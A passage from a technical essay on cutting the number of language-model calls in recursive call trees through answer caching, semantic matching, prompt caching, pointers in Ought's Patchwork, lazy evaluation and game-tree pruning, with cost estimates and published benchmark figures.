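A 50% hit rate at every level saves 98% of the calls at depth 6 because the savings multiply from level to level. The same hit rate on the bottom level alone would leave about 11,700 calls, and on the first level alone about 9,800.

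Growth stops being exponential when b(1 - h) falls to 1, which requires

h = 1 - 1/b

The threshold hit rate is 80% at b = 5, 90% at b = 10 and 95% at b = 20, so wide trees need very high hit rates. Below the threshold, a cache allows a few more levels for the same number of calls, but the number still grows exponentially with depth. At b = 5 and a hit rate of 50%, going from depth 6 to depth 10 multiplies the number of calls by 39.

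These figures assume the same hit rate at every level and throughout the run. But the table starts empty, so most early lookups miss. These misses are often near the top of the recursion, where a hit would save the most.

Counting repeated questions in the log of a run without a cache can overestimate h, because many of them would never come up if the program had reused the answers above them. In the earlier tree of 93 million Turing-machine questions, almost every question is a repeat, but a run with a cache makes only 136 lookups, of which 76 (56%) are hits. That hit rate is enough to stop nearly all the growth, because each call in this tree asks only about 2.3 questions. A fair estimate of h comes from going through the log in the order of the calls, skipping everything below a repeated question, and counting the hits among the questions that are left. This shows whether a cache is worth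 building without making any new model calls.

### Which tasks repeat their questions

Questions repeat when different routes lead to the same sub-problem. In tic-tac-toe, the game tree has 549,946 positions if each order of moves counts separately, but only 5,478 different boards. A search for a proof may need the same lemma in many branches, as Vaniver expected, and an analysis of a large program may keep returning to a function that many other functions use. No questions repeat in jobs like processing the earlier 10-million-token document. Open-ended research probably repeats few questions word for word, because each question comes with its own background.

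A caller can sometimes make questions repeat by leaving out information that doesn't affect the answer. In the earlier search for rooms for 20 meetings, every sub-call receives a different partial timetable, so no two keys match. The caller could instead pass only the remaining meetings and the rooms each can still use. Then, if the first meeting doesn't clash with any of the others, all three of its possible rooms lead to the same question about the other 19, which only has to be answered once.

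Most published hit rates are for questions from users, which aren't a close substitute for the sub-questions in a call tree. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, replayed 120,000 web search queries and found that 30% had no other query in the set with the same meaning. Even with perfect matching, the hit rate would therefore be below 70%, which is less than the threshold for b = 5. Sub-questions might repeat more often because they all serve the same top-level question, or they might hardly repeat at all.

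### What belongs in the key

If the key leaves out something that affects the answer, the program will return wrong answers. *MeanCache* (2024) gives an example in which a user asks for Python code to draw a line and then says "Change the color to red". Later the user asks for a circle and again says "Change the color to red". GPTCache, a widely used caching program, matches the two follow-ups and returns the code for the line. In a test with queries that should all have gone to the model, GPTCache produced 54 false hits, while MeanCache, which also compares the conversation so far, produced three.

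Adding too much to the key causes the opposite problem. As mentioned earlier, budgets have this effect, since 300 calls to spend and 299 give the same question two different keys. Ought expected this to reduce the number of hits substantially, and Patchwork's notes propose three remedies:

- Show budgets only to the nearest power of ten, as Christiano did in some of his programs.
- Hide the exact budget behind a pointer, so that a worker sees it only on request.
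- Replace exact matching with a method that predicts what a worker would do in a similar context.

Rounding is the simplest option, but a worker with 40 calls left may then see "100" and plan to make more calls than remain. Rounding down avoids this.

The program can also leave the budget out of the key and store it with the answer. It then reuses the answer only if the call that produced it had at least as large a budget as the new call. Chess programs use a similar rule. They store how many moves ahead they searched from each position, and search again if they now need to look further. The same rule works for depth limits. Without it, an answer from the deepest level, where the sub-call wasn't allowed to split the question, could be reused near the top in place of a more thorough one.

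### One answer for every asker

Patchwork stores actions as well as data. Each time a person acts in some context, such as by asking a sub-question or replying, the program records the context and the action. If the same context comes up again, the program repeats the action without consulting anyone. This assumes that the person is what Ought calls a "pure function from contexts to actions", meaning that they always take the same action in the same context.

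People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and neither do language models, which normally choose their words partly at random. A cache makes a run more consistent by reusing the first reply to a question for the rest of the run, but this breaks any method that relies on asking again. A caller that repeats a question to check the answer will get back the same stored text, which looks like confirmation but adds no evidence. Similarly, if the caller asks three times and takes a vote, the three answers will always agree. When the caller wants a fresh answer, it can add an attempt number to the cache key.

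A stored error also reaches every branch that reuses it. If five branches need the same fact and share the answer from a single call that is right 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that all five get a wrong answer.

| How the caller uses the five branches | Five independent calls | One stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the majority view | Right 99.1% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
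| Needs all five to be right | Right 59% of the time | Right 90% of the time |

On average, 0.5 branches go wrong with or without the cache. The cache makes them go wrong together, which is worse when the branches are meant to check each other and better when all of them have to be right. The difference is smaller in practice because copies of one model often make the same mistake even without a cache.

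Some of the calls a cache saves can be used to make its answers more accurate. Under the same assumptions, making five calls and storing the majority answer reduces the chance of an error from 10% to 0.9%. For a question that comes up 200 times, this still saves 195 calls. It makes sense to use the most calls to check the answers that the run uses most often.

The program should also record which stored answers each new answer relied on. If a stored answer turns out to be wrong, the program can delete it and everything built on it. Ought describes a less drastic version for human workers, in which work that depends on a changed answer is marked as stale until someone revises it.

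If the program keeps the table after a run ends, the stored facts can go out of date. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this on multi-step questions, editing the underlying facts during the test. Reusing verified answers raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 37.9% to 64.8% with fewer calls. The gain was large because the model often made mistakes when it worked through the steps from scratch. On unedited facts, it answered 63% of two-step questions correctly but only 19% of four-step ones.

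Many systems decide whether to keep a stored answer by adding a point each time it proves right and removing one each time it proves wrong. Zhou and colleagues show why this works poorly when a change makes an entry less reliable but still usually right. Suppose a stored method for answering a type of question was right 95% of the time, and a change in the facts lowers this to 75%. Its score still rises by an average of half a point per use, so the system may never drop it. If each failure instead removes seven points, the score rises by an average of 0.6 per use before the change and falls by 1 after it. The score also needs a ceiling, because otherwise an entry with a long good record would have to lose all its accumulated points before being dropped. In their tests, the simple counters left about half of 156 outdated entries in use at the end, compared with 2% for a rule that weighted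 failures properly.

Facts seldom change during a run of a few minutes, so the simplest way to avoid stale answers is to empty the table after each run. But a coding agent edits the files it asks about, so the key has to include the file's version.

### Matching by meaning

Exact matching misses questions that differ only in wording. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?". A *semantic cache* tries to match such pairs by converting each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly captures its meaning. For a new question, it finds the stored question with the closest embedding and reuses its answer if the similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.97 out of 1.

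Schroeder and colleagues found that correct and incorrect matches had largely overlapping similarity scores, so any single threshold either misses many correct matches or accepts many incorrect ones. For example, "What is 300 * 5019?" and "What is 300 * 5091?" are almost the same text but have different answers. Their system, vCache, learns a separate rule for each stored question. When a match is uncertain, vCache calls the model and uses the reply to learn whether the match would have been right. The rules are meant to keep errors within a maximum rate set by the user.

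Cui and colleagues compared vCache with fixed thresholds and with their own system, Surplus, which combines the evidence from different wordings of the same question. The table gives hit rates when at most 1% of all queries may receive a wrong stored answer.

| Queries | Fixed threshold of 0.97 | vCache | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 65.6%, over the error limit | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Classification prompts | 15.9% | 17.4% | 25.5% |
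| Web searches | 23.2%, over the error limit | 3.5% | 6.9% |

The fixed threshold achieved high hit rates on two of the three sets by returning too many wrong answers. In its worst run, about 5% of all queries received a wrong answer. The systems that stayed within the error limit had much lower hit rates. If sub-questions matched as often as Surplus's chat prompts, the tree of 19,531 calls would shrink to about 3,700. At Surplus's hit rate for web searches, about 13,000 calls would remain.

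The 1% limit is also looser than it sounds because it measures errors as a share of all queries, including those the model answered. With a hit rate of 3.5%, up to 29% of the reused answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit. On the three sets, vCache made between 12% and 55% of the errors the limit allowed.

The hit rate depends heavily on the method used to judge whether two answers are equivalent. The figures above for the chat prompts rely on labels that came with the benchmark. When Cui and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge the matches in one of the test orders, Surplus's hit rate at the 1% limit was only 4.8% and vCache's was 3.0%.

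vCache would probably find few matches in a single call tree. It never reuses an answer until the model has checked at least four earlier matches against it, and a tree with a few hundred questions may not ask any of them that often. Its guarantee is also about agreement with what the model would have said, not about truth. If the model gets only 19% of four-step questions right, a cache that reproduces its answers perfectly will be wrong 81% of the time.

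Caches can reach very high hit rates when questions follow a template. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GenCache, which builds a new response from the pattern of earlier ones, on 10,000 instructions about finding items to buy. Over 97% of lookups were hits, and about 2% were wrong. When the wording varied more, the hit rate fell to 84% and the share of wrong hits rose. Exact matching produced no hits. GenCache's hit rates are above the threshold for b = 5, but the prompts were synthetic and very similar to each other.

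Even a small rate of false matches adds up in a large tree. A run with b = 5, depth 6 and a 50% hit rate makes about 811 lookups.

| False matches per lookup | Expected in 811 lookups | Chance of none | Expected in 5,000 lookups | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 | 0.03% | 50 | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 44% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.08 | 92% | 0.5 | 61% |

A false match near the top of the call tree can replace a whole branch with the answer to a different question. Callers then use that answer, and the program stores their results too, so later lookups can spread the error even when they match exactly.

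Loosening the match to reach the 80% threshold doesn't work either. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) proves that if a share r of the questions have a correct stored answer and the hit rate h is higher than r, at least 1 - r/h of the hits are false. For example, if half the questions have a correct stored answer, a cache with an 80% hit rate is wrong on at least 37.5% of its hits.

In a call tree, making the questions more uniform is usually safer than matching them by meaning. The instructions can require sub-questions to follow a fixed form, such as an operation followed by a file's name and version, and the program can standardize spacing and the order of lists before it builds the key. Exact matching then finds many of the same repeats. If matching by meaning is still necessary, a cheap model can check each proposed match. At the prices given earlier, a check costs about one-eightieth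 as much as the call it might save.

Random checks can measure how often the remaining matches are wrong. For a random share of matches, Surplus calls the model anyway and compares the new answer with the stored one. If that share is 5%, each wrong match it finds represents about 19 others that it missed. These checks take more computation in a call tree than in a search service, because a fresh answer may need a branch of new calls. Checking mainly near the bottom of the tree takes less computation but reveals less about false matches higher up.

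### Prompt caching lowers the price of a call

Model providers offer a different service called *prompt caching*. When many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, the provider keeps the results of processing that text and charges less for it the next time. The model still reads the rest of the prompt and writes a new answer instead of reusing a stored one, so prompt caching doesn't create shared errors or false matches.

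The table combines the announced price of Claude Fable 5.2 with rates for two other models from Anthropic's *Pricing*, all per million input tokens.

| Model | Normal input | Input read from the cache | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | 90% |

The discount for cached input on the largest models has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists normal input at $10 per million tokens for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but cached input at $1 for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1.

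Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store shared prompt text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Five-minute storage saves money after one reuse and one-hour storage after two, so both are worthwhile in almost any tree of calls with shared instructions. The stored text can be reused only if it is identical each time and comes at the start of the prompt, before anything that changes between calls, such as the question or the time of day.

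With the shared instructions from the earlier estimate, the discount roughly halves the price of a call to Claude Fable 5.2. The tree of depth 6 then costs about $1,125 instead of $2,344, but it still makes 19,531 calls and grows fivefold with each level. At b = 5, the saving offsets the cost of less than half a level of added depth. Anthropic also takes 50% off batches of requests that can wait, and the two discounts can be combined. Together they would cut the price to about a quarter of the original, which offsets the cost of less than one added level.

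Storing answers reduces the number of calls, and prompt caching makes the shared instructions in the remaining calls cheaper. With both, and a 50% hit rate for stored answers, the same tree would cost about $23.

### Stored answers in the LongCoT-mini experiment

One of the few experiments to combine recursion with stored answers used LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems whose parts depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on these problems, both directly and as an RLM with a depth limit of 1. They also tried adding hints on how to divide the problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

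| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Direct call with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The hints require the RLM to start with a planning call that lists the sub-problems and which ones depend on which. The root then sends out every sub-problem whose inputs are ready, copying the values each one needs into its prompt. It must verify each answer before another sub-problem uses it, either by asking again in different words or by checking that the value is plausible. Verified answers go into a Python dictionary that lasts for the whole run. The root must ignore any value that isn't in the dictionary, even one from an earlier turn, and must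 assemble the final answer from the dictionary.

The dictionary uses each sub-problem's label in the plan as its key, so the program doesn't need to detect that two questions are the same. This can avoid many calls when several parts need the same result. Suppose a problem has 20 parts, and each part after the second needs the results of the two before it. Solving the last part recursively without storing results takes 13,529 calls. Using the dictionary reduces this to 20, plus any calls for planning and checking.

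Without hints, the RLM did much better than a direct call on logic and chess but much worse on maths and computer science. With hints, it beat the direct call without hints in all five subjects. A similar set of hints raised the direct call's maths score but lowered its overall score, so the hints alone don't explain the RLM's gain.

No run measures the dictionary's effect separately. The hints introduced planning, delegation, verification and storage all at once, and any of them could account for most of the rise from 50.6 to 65.6. A direct test would keep the rest of the hints but recompute the inputs for each sub-problem. The difference in calls would show how many the dictionary saved, and the difference in scores would show whether sharing one verified answer was better or worse than relying on several computed separately.

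## Using pointers so that one stored answer covers many cases

In the LongCoT-mini runs, the root copied the values each sub-problem needed into that sub-problem's prompt, so a stored reply can't be reused if any of those values changes. A pointer can replace the value in the prompt. The worker can see that a value exists and pass it on, but she has to open the pointer to read it. If she acts without opening it, the value can't have influenced her action, so the program can repeat that action for any other value.

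### How a worker uses pointers

Ought's Patchwork program displays pointers as either locked or unlocked. A locked pointer appears only as a label, such as `$12`, while an unlocked pointer also shows the text it refers to, as in `[$1: Hello, world]`. A worker can read her question, her notes and the sub-questions she has asked. The answers to those sub-questions start out locked, as `$a1`, `$a2` and so on. The records of how other workers reached those answers also start out locked.

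A worker can ask a sub-question, rewrite her notes, unlock a pointer to read its contents, or reply. In the earlier multiplication example, the worker at the top read the results of 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019 before asking for their sum. With pointers, she could ask "What is `$a1` plus `$a2`?" without reading either. If she unlocks an answer that isn't ready, her work pauses until it is. She can also hide parts of her question by putting them in square brackets, so that "What is [300] * [5019]?" reaches the next worker as "What is `$1` * `$2`?"

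Pointers also let a worker with a small context handle large data. Ought notes that without pointers, workers can't sort a list of a million items, because the list is too large to give to the first worker. A pointer lets that worker receive just the first item and a pointer to the rest, or a book's opening sentences and a pointer to the next passage. How the data is arranged affects the depth of the tree. In a chain, reaching the last of a million items means following a million pointers, but if each pointer leads to half of the remaining items, any item can be reached in about 20.

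The text behind a pointer never changes. Ought chose this rule to keep a worker's job simple. She only has to return whatever will most help the person who asked. If workers could alter shared data, they would also have to consider effects on distant parts of the tree. The rule also helps caching, because a stored answer about an unchanging text can't go out of date.

### Pointers to other participants

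In strong HCH, a pointer can refer to a participant as well as to a text. When a caller sends a message to participant `@1`, the caller gets back a reply and a new pointer, `@2`, which refers to the same participant after the exchange. `@1` still refers to the participant as she was before it. The caller can therefore send two different follow-up questions to `@2`, and neither answer will influence the other. The caller can also give `@2` to a third person, who can continue the conversation.

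The program returns to an earlier version of a participant by giving her written record to a new worker, or by sending a language model the earlier exchange with a different final message.

Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a proposal for a practical design, leaves out conversations in which one worker asks another follow-up questions. It argues that they add little once workers have pointers to data, because people with so little time can't build up much understanding for a follow-up question to use. This argument is weaker for a model that has just read 50,000 tokens, since asking it a follow-up question can save another call from working through the same material. Pointers to text are also enough to give strong HCH its larger complexity class. Conversations make caching less effective because they lengthen the key and make matches rarer.

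### Finding the length of a list

Suppose workers have to count the items in lists of letters. If each question contains the full list, there are 11,881,376 different questions about lists of five letters alone, and answering all of them would not cover a list of six.

With pointers, a worker can meet only four contexts:

| What the worker sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| "How long is `$1`?" | Unlocks `$1` |
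| "How long is `[$1: an empty list]`?" | Replies "0" |
| "How long is `[$1: the item $2, then the list $3]`?" | Asks "How long is `$3`?" |
| The same context, plus her sub-question and its locked answer `$a1` | Replies "one more than `$a1`" |

The program can learn all four actions from a single list with one item. It can then count a list of any length without consulting anyone. This works only if it restarts the pointer numbering in each context, so that the next worker sees `$3` as `$1` and her question matches the one in the first row.

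The last row shows that how widely a reply can be reused depends on what the worker opens. If she unlocked `$a1` and found a 6, her reply of "7" would be useful only for lists of seven items. If she leaves it locked, her reply works for lists of every length, but the result for a list of three is "one more than one more than one more than 0". Turning that into an ordinary number takes another short procedure, with a separate case for each of the ten digits.

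A list of a million items still requires 3,000,002 actions, and the tree is a million levels deep. The program takes all these actions from its table, so they need no model calls or human decisions.

### Stored actions and stored answers

Stored actions and stored answers need different keys. The action for "How long is `$1`?" is always to unlock `$1`, so its key doesn't need to include what `$1` points to. The answer depends on the list, so its key has to identify the list. If a program stored the answer under the action's key, it would return the length of the first list it counted for every list.

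Patchwork can identify a text by its address, without anyone reading it. When a worker creates a text that already exists, the program returns the address of the existing copy. Two pointers to identical lists therefore have the same address, so an answer about one can be reused for the other.

A system can use both kinds of storage. In the earlier example of 20 parts that each depend on the previous two, recomputing everything took 13,529 calls. If every part follows the same procedure, stored actions let a machine make all 13,529 calls without a model, while stored answers reduce the number of calls to 20.

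Reusing an action this way doesn't require judging whether two questions mean the same thing, so it avoids the false matches of a semantic cache. It can still repeat a bad decision: if a worker splits all documents into chapters without checking their contents, the program will do the same to a spreadsheet.

### Two expressions that automated all the rest

Ought's 2018 progress report, *Foundations*, demonstrates stored actions with Affable, a successor to Patchwork. Derek Elkins wrote Affable in Haskell to check that a limited number of human decisions could automate any computation.

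He used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function and the only operation is to apply one function to another. In its notation, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives, and λx.λy.x takes two inputs in turn and returns the first. Elkins asked what each of these two expressions evaluates to, and worked through the sub-questions himself:

- (λx.x)(λy.y), which gives λy.y
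- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which gives λw.w

After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression without further human decisions. The later expressions included exponentiation and infinite loops.

Two examples can be enough because the language has only three kinds of expression: variables, functions, and applications of one expression to another. Elkins followed the CEK machine, a standard procedure that keeps track of the current expression, the values of the variables so far, and what to do with the result. Each step depends on the outermost form of the expression, so everything inside it can stay behind pointers. The short expression covers nearly all the steps. Elkins probably needed the longer one as well because it adds a case where the value needed isn't the most recent, and the machine has to look past the value of y to find the value of x.

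Affable can export its stored actions as readable Haskell code, and Elkins checked that code by reading it. This is better evidence than testing, because no number of tests could cover every possible expression.

### What the demonstration proves

Elkins's decisions had become a program, so going deeper no longer needed any judgment, but the program still had to carry out every step. The lambda calculus usually represents a number n as a function that applies another function n times. Counting to 2^20 this way takes at least 1,048,576 applications. If each were a call to a cheap model at 0.15 cents, the total would be about $1,573, whereas a laptop can do the same work in seconds.

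Stored actions cannot make an infinite loop finish. The expression (λx.x x)(λx.x x) turns into itself, so the machine always has a stored action for the next step and never stops. Patchwork had a similar problem and needed a special check for endless automation because it had no budgets. A cap on steps is still necessary, even when each step takes almost no computation.

The lambda calculus can express anything a computer can compute, so in theory the two examples automated every possible program, but someone still has to write each one. Nobody knows how to write a lambda expression that explains why a character in a novel behaved as she did. Elkins also started from a procedure that computer scientists already knew, and a current model could write an equivalent evaluator in one call. Affable showed that recorded answers can turn into correct general code, but it didn't test whether people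 can find a reusable procedure for a question that doesn't already have one.

How much reuse is possible depends on how far the work depends on the content:

| Task | What workers have to read | New decisions as the lists grow |
|---|---|---|
| Count the items in a list | Only whether the list has ended | None after the first few |
| Check that letters are in alphabetical order | Two letters at a time | At most 676 letter comparisons in total, plus a few for the procedure |
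| Check that essays are in order of quality | Two essays at a time | One for every neighbouring pair |

Patchwork's demonstration, which checks that a short list is sorted, is of the middle kind. With a list of 1,000 essays, the program can reuse its method of going through the list, but it still has to make 999 new comparisons.

In many call trees, as in the essay task, the lowest calls read new material. Suppose every bottom call in the tree with b = 5 and depth 6 has to read its own text, while all the calls above it can use stored actions. The stored actions then save only one-fifth, reducing the number of model calls from 19,531 to 15,625 and the cost from $2,344 to $1,875.

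### Handles and loops in Recursive Language Models

An RLM reaches a similar result more directly. The variable that holds the prompt works like a locked pointer, and Zhang and colleagues call it a "symbolic handle". The root itself writes the loop over the text, whereas Affable would have assembled the same loop from a series of recorded decisions. The root can count a list with one line of Python and no sub-calls.

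Loops can also replace levels of delegation. The earlier limit of 100 replies per caller applies only if the caller reads the replies. An RLM can instead store 10,000 replies in variables and count or sort them with code, so the call tree stays at depth 1.

Zhang and colleagues ran two coding agents with the text either in the model's context or in a file. This comes close to testing the effect of the handle alone. The table gives the score with the text in context first, then the score with it in a file.

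| Agent and model | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 18.0, then 64.0 | 32.0, then 52.0 | 3.1, then 4.8 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | 12.0, then 40.0 | 36.0, then 24.0 | 0.0, then 2.1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.0, then 62.0 | 40.2, then 48.0 | 0.1, then 6.5 |

The large gains on CodeQA come partly from texts that were too long for the model's context. The OOLONG texts are much shorter, and the results on them are mixed. With only 50 questions, the differences could be due to chance. The savings are clearer, since moving the text to a file lowered Claude Code's mean cost from $3.43 to $0.98 on OOLONG and from $6.75 to $2.99 on OOLONG-Pairs.

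Putting the input in a file did little to improve scores on OOLONG-Pairs, but GPT-5 scored 43.9 as an RLM with no sub-calls. One likely reason is that the benchmark's answers can be very long lists. An RLM can build such a list in a variable and return it without reading it, so it has a pointer to its output as well as its input.

### A loop written in advance

The λ-RLM program goes further and doesn't have the model write the loop. Its library has a few fixed operations, such as splitting a text, applying the same step to every piece, filtering the results and merging them. The model sees the first 500 characters and picks one of six task types. Ordinary code then chooses the piece size and runs the whole plan, and the model reads only the pieces left after the last split.

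The fixed plan works especially well when the program can combine results without reading any text. Comparing every pair of 1,000 entries takes 499,500 comparisons, but if each comparison depends only on the entries' labels, the model only needs to assign 1,000 labels.

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* compares this program with an ordinary RLM, using nine open models on four tasks. The paper reports that the fixed library scored higher in 29 of 36 comparisons and answered about three to six times as fast. Its individual scores average 44.9 for the fixed library and 30.6 for the ordinary RLM, a gap of 14.3 points, though the paper's summary gives the gap as 19.4. When the researchers let Qwen3-8B write its own code again, its OOLONG score fell from 48.3 to 24.1.

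The ordinary RLM won four of its seven comparisons on CodeQA, where the best way to search depends on what the files contain. Unlike a fixed plan, a model that writes its own code can follow a reference to another file or reread something. The fixed library won all 12 comparisons with the weakest models but only 6 of 12 with the strongest. Today's leading models write much better code than any of the nine models, so the library's accuracy advantage may be small or gone for them, though a known number of calls would still be useful.

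### What pointers cost

Opening a pointer adds a step. Suppose a model starts with 1,000 tokens and opens ten pointers one at a time, each leading to a 1,000-token text. If it rereads its whole context after opening each one, it processes 66,000 tokens, compared with 11,000 if it had received everything at once. Prompt caching makes rereading take much less computation, but doesn't remove the delay from opening the pointers one at a time.

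Workers who can't see the details also miss shortcuts, such as setting aside the zeros in 300 * 5019. A worker who sees only `$1` * `$2` has to use the general method, which takes 12 single-digit products followed by a series of additions. In return, the 100 possible products of two digits cover all 8.1 million ways to multiply a three-digit number by a four-digit one. The general method is worth the extra steps only if enough different multiplications come up.

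Pointers make answers harder to check, because a reply such as "one more than `$a1`" means little until the reviewer follows the pointer. Patchwork's records also don't show which pointers a worker unlocked, so a reviewer can't tell whether she read the passage her answer depends on. A failed answer can also be passed along unread, as in Ought's example of a worker who receives the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Each answer therefore needs a visible mark that shows whether it succeeded, even while its content stays locked.

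Choosing what to open is the hardest part. Opening a pointer that could hold any of 1,000 values turns one reusable context into 1,000 separate ones, and opening a second such pointer turns those into a million. But if a worker opens too little, she may choose an action that is wrong for many of the values. A good compromise is a narrow question about the hidden text. A worker reviewing contracts could ask whether `$1` is a lease, a loan or something else, and continue in one of three contexts. Another call still has to read the contract, but the work that follows from its short answer can be reused for other contracts of the same type.

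The wording of a question can also prevent reuse, since "How long is `$1`?" and "How many items are in `$1`?" don't match. A variant called meta-execution hides the question. Workers receive a task such as "What should a worker do in situation `#1`?" and open the situation word by word, or even letter by letter. They see so little at a time that their contexts repeat often. Ought thinks that without meta-execution, caching can never fully automate replies in new contexts. But Ought left it out of its first design because each ordinary action would require a lot of this work, and people would have to do it for a long time before the program could take over.

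### The missing test on open-ended questions

No published experiment measures how often stored actions can be reused on open-ended questions. In a 2018 update, Ought said it would delay extensive experiments until it had a web app that could reuse people's actions. The sessions with SAT questions used an app that had pointers but no automation, so they can't show how many of the participants' decisions a program could have repeated.

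Ought's early internal trials suggest that people find it hard to leave pointers closed. Ought first told participants not to open too many, then dropped the rule to make taking part simpler. Reuse depends on this restraint. Models may follow such a rule more reliably than people, but that needs testing.

The RLM results provide little of the missing evidence. OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs involve labelling and counting, which suit a loop, and Zhang and colleagues say that harder and more natural tasks remain underexplored. A direct test would give the same models the same open-ended questions twice, once with full text and once with pointers, and record every action both times. It would compare answer quality, the total number of steps and the share of steps that still required a model. The test should use questions that weren't used to fill the table, because a program can always repeat the decisions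 it has recorded for the same question.

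## Postponing or skipping sub-questions

A locked pointer can refer to an answer that doesn't exist yet. The program can then postpone the sub-question until someone needs the answer's content, and skip it if nobody does. Programmers call this *lazy evaluation*, and Ought mentions it as a possible way to reduce human work.

### Passing on an unfinished answer

In Ought's Patchwork program, a worker can ask three questions in a row, using the locked answer to each question in the next one. She has to wait only when she opens the third answer.

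Passing answers along without reading them reduces waiting, but it reduces the number of calls only if the program also delays each sub-question until something tries to read its answer. If callers read a fraction u of the answers, the effective branching factor falls from b to ub. With b = 5 and u = 60%, it is 3, and a tree of depth 6 has 1,093 calls instead of 19,531. The number of calls still grows exponentially with depth unless u is at most 1/b, which is 20% when b = 5.

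Lazy evaluation is most useful when a caller has to request something before it can tell how much of it will matter. Few callers leave four out of five answers unopened, because a caller that adds up five results needs them all, and one that can tell in advance that it won't need an answer can skip the request. But if a reply is a report with a summary and ten sections, each behind its own pointer, and the caller opens only the summary and two sections, the model doesn't have to write the other eight.

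Lazy evaluation also needs stored answers, because otherwise a postponed sub-question runs again each time its answer is needed. Hughes's *Lazy Memo-functions* describes this problem in a lambda-calculus interpreter that passes arguments unevaluated. Some expressions take exponentially longer unless the interpreter stores its results.

Some systems even postpone writing the sub-questions. *ReCAP* (2025) lists the sub-tasks in order, works only on the first, and revises the rest of the list once it has the result. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) writes one sub-question at a time, and after each answer a small separate model checks whether the answers so far are enough.

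### Stopping once the result is settled

Hughes gives the example of a program that checks whether a person drinks or smokes. If the answer to "Do you drink?" is yes, the program can skip "Do you smoke?"

Suppose five sub-questions each have an independent 50% chance of a yes, and one yes is enough to answer the main question. Asking them one at a time and stopping at the first yes takes 1.94 sub-calls on average instead of five. The order matters when the sub-questions differ. If one takes a single call and has a 30% chance of a yes, and another takes 50 calls and has a 60% chance, asking the single-call question first takes 36 calls on average, compared with 50.4 in the reverse order.

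Game programs rely heavily on this kind of saving. A player has a winning position if at least one move works against every possible reply, so the search alternates between "or" questions and "and" questions. The standard method, *alpha-beta pruning*, extends the idea to scores. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees 6 points, then finds that the opponent can limit a second move to 4. It can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they can't raise the score that move guarantees.

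In *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, Knuth and Moore (1975) showed that with b moves per position and an even depth d, a program that always happens to try the best move first has to examine 2b^(d/2) - 1 final positions. With b = 5 and d = 6, that is 249 instead of 15,625. The program needs 125 of these to show that the first player can get at least a certain score, and 125 to show that the opponent can prevent anything higher. The position reached when both sides play their best belongs to both groups but is counted only once, so the total is 249 rather than 250.

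If a call tree had this structure, it would need 491 calls instead of 19,531, and its cost at 12 cents a call would fall from $2,344 to about $59. But the number of calls still grows exponentially, by a factor of about √5, or 2.24, with each level. At depth 12, the best case has 31,249 final positions, about twice as many as a full tree has at depth 6. Perfect ordering therefore roughly doubles the depth that a given budget allows.

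With the worst ordering, pruning saves nothing. Lecture notes by Sturtevant (2013) give b^(3d/4) for an "average" ordering, or about 1,400 final positions in this example.

Good game programs come close to the best case. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) examined three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. In positions where a single move could end the search, the success rate of the first move tried was usually above 90%, but it fell to about 75% near the bottom of the Othello tree. The programs had already searched each position to a smaller depth and stored the best move to try first. Stored results also let them recognise repeated positions, which reduced the smallest possible tree by a factor of four for chess at depth 9 and a factor of nine for checkers at depth 15.

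A language model could likewise guess which sub-question is most likely to settle the main question, but its first guess may be right much less often than a tuned chess program's. Many questions can't be settled by answering only some of their sub-questions. For example, a summary of ten chapters needs all ten, whatever the first one contains.

### Trying the question before splitting it

A call can try to answer its question directly and split it only if that fails. If failures are rare, the tree stays small, as in the earlier example of calls that split 18% of the time. With b = 5 and a 15% failure rate at every level, the effective branching factor is 0.75 and the tree averages 4 calls. If each split also needs one call to write the sub-questions and another to combine the answers, the average rises to 5.2.

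The failure rate has to stay below the same 20% threshold, and it is usually higher near the top, where the questions are hardest. If the top question always fails, half of its five sub-questions fail, and 15% fail below that, the average is 56 calls. Trying to answer a question before splitting it is still nearly always worthwhile. An attempt that takes one call and might avoid a branch of 20 lowers the average number of calls if it succeeds more than 5% of the time.

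*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on agents that act in simulated environments. One model attempts the task and reports whether it succeeded. If it reports failure, a planner divides the task into steps, usually three to five, and marks whether all must succeed or only one. Each step then goes through the same procedure, up to a maximum depth. The table gives success rates for GPT-3.5.

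| Method | Household tasks | Online shopping | Crafting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Several attempts at the whole task | 47.8% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Splitting only on failure | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

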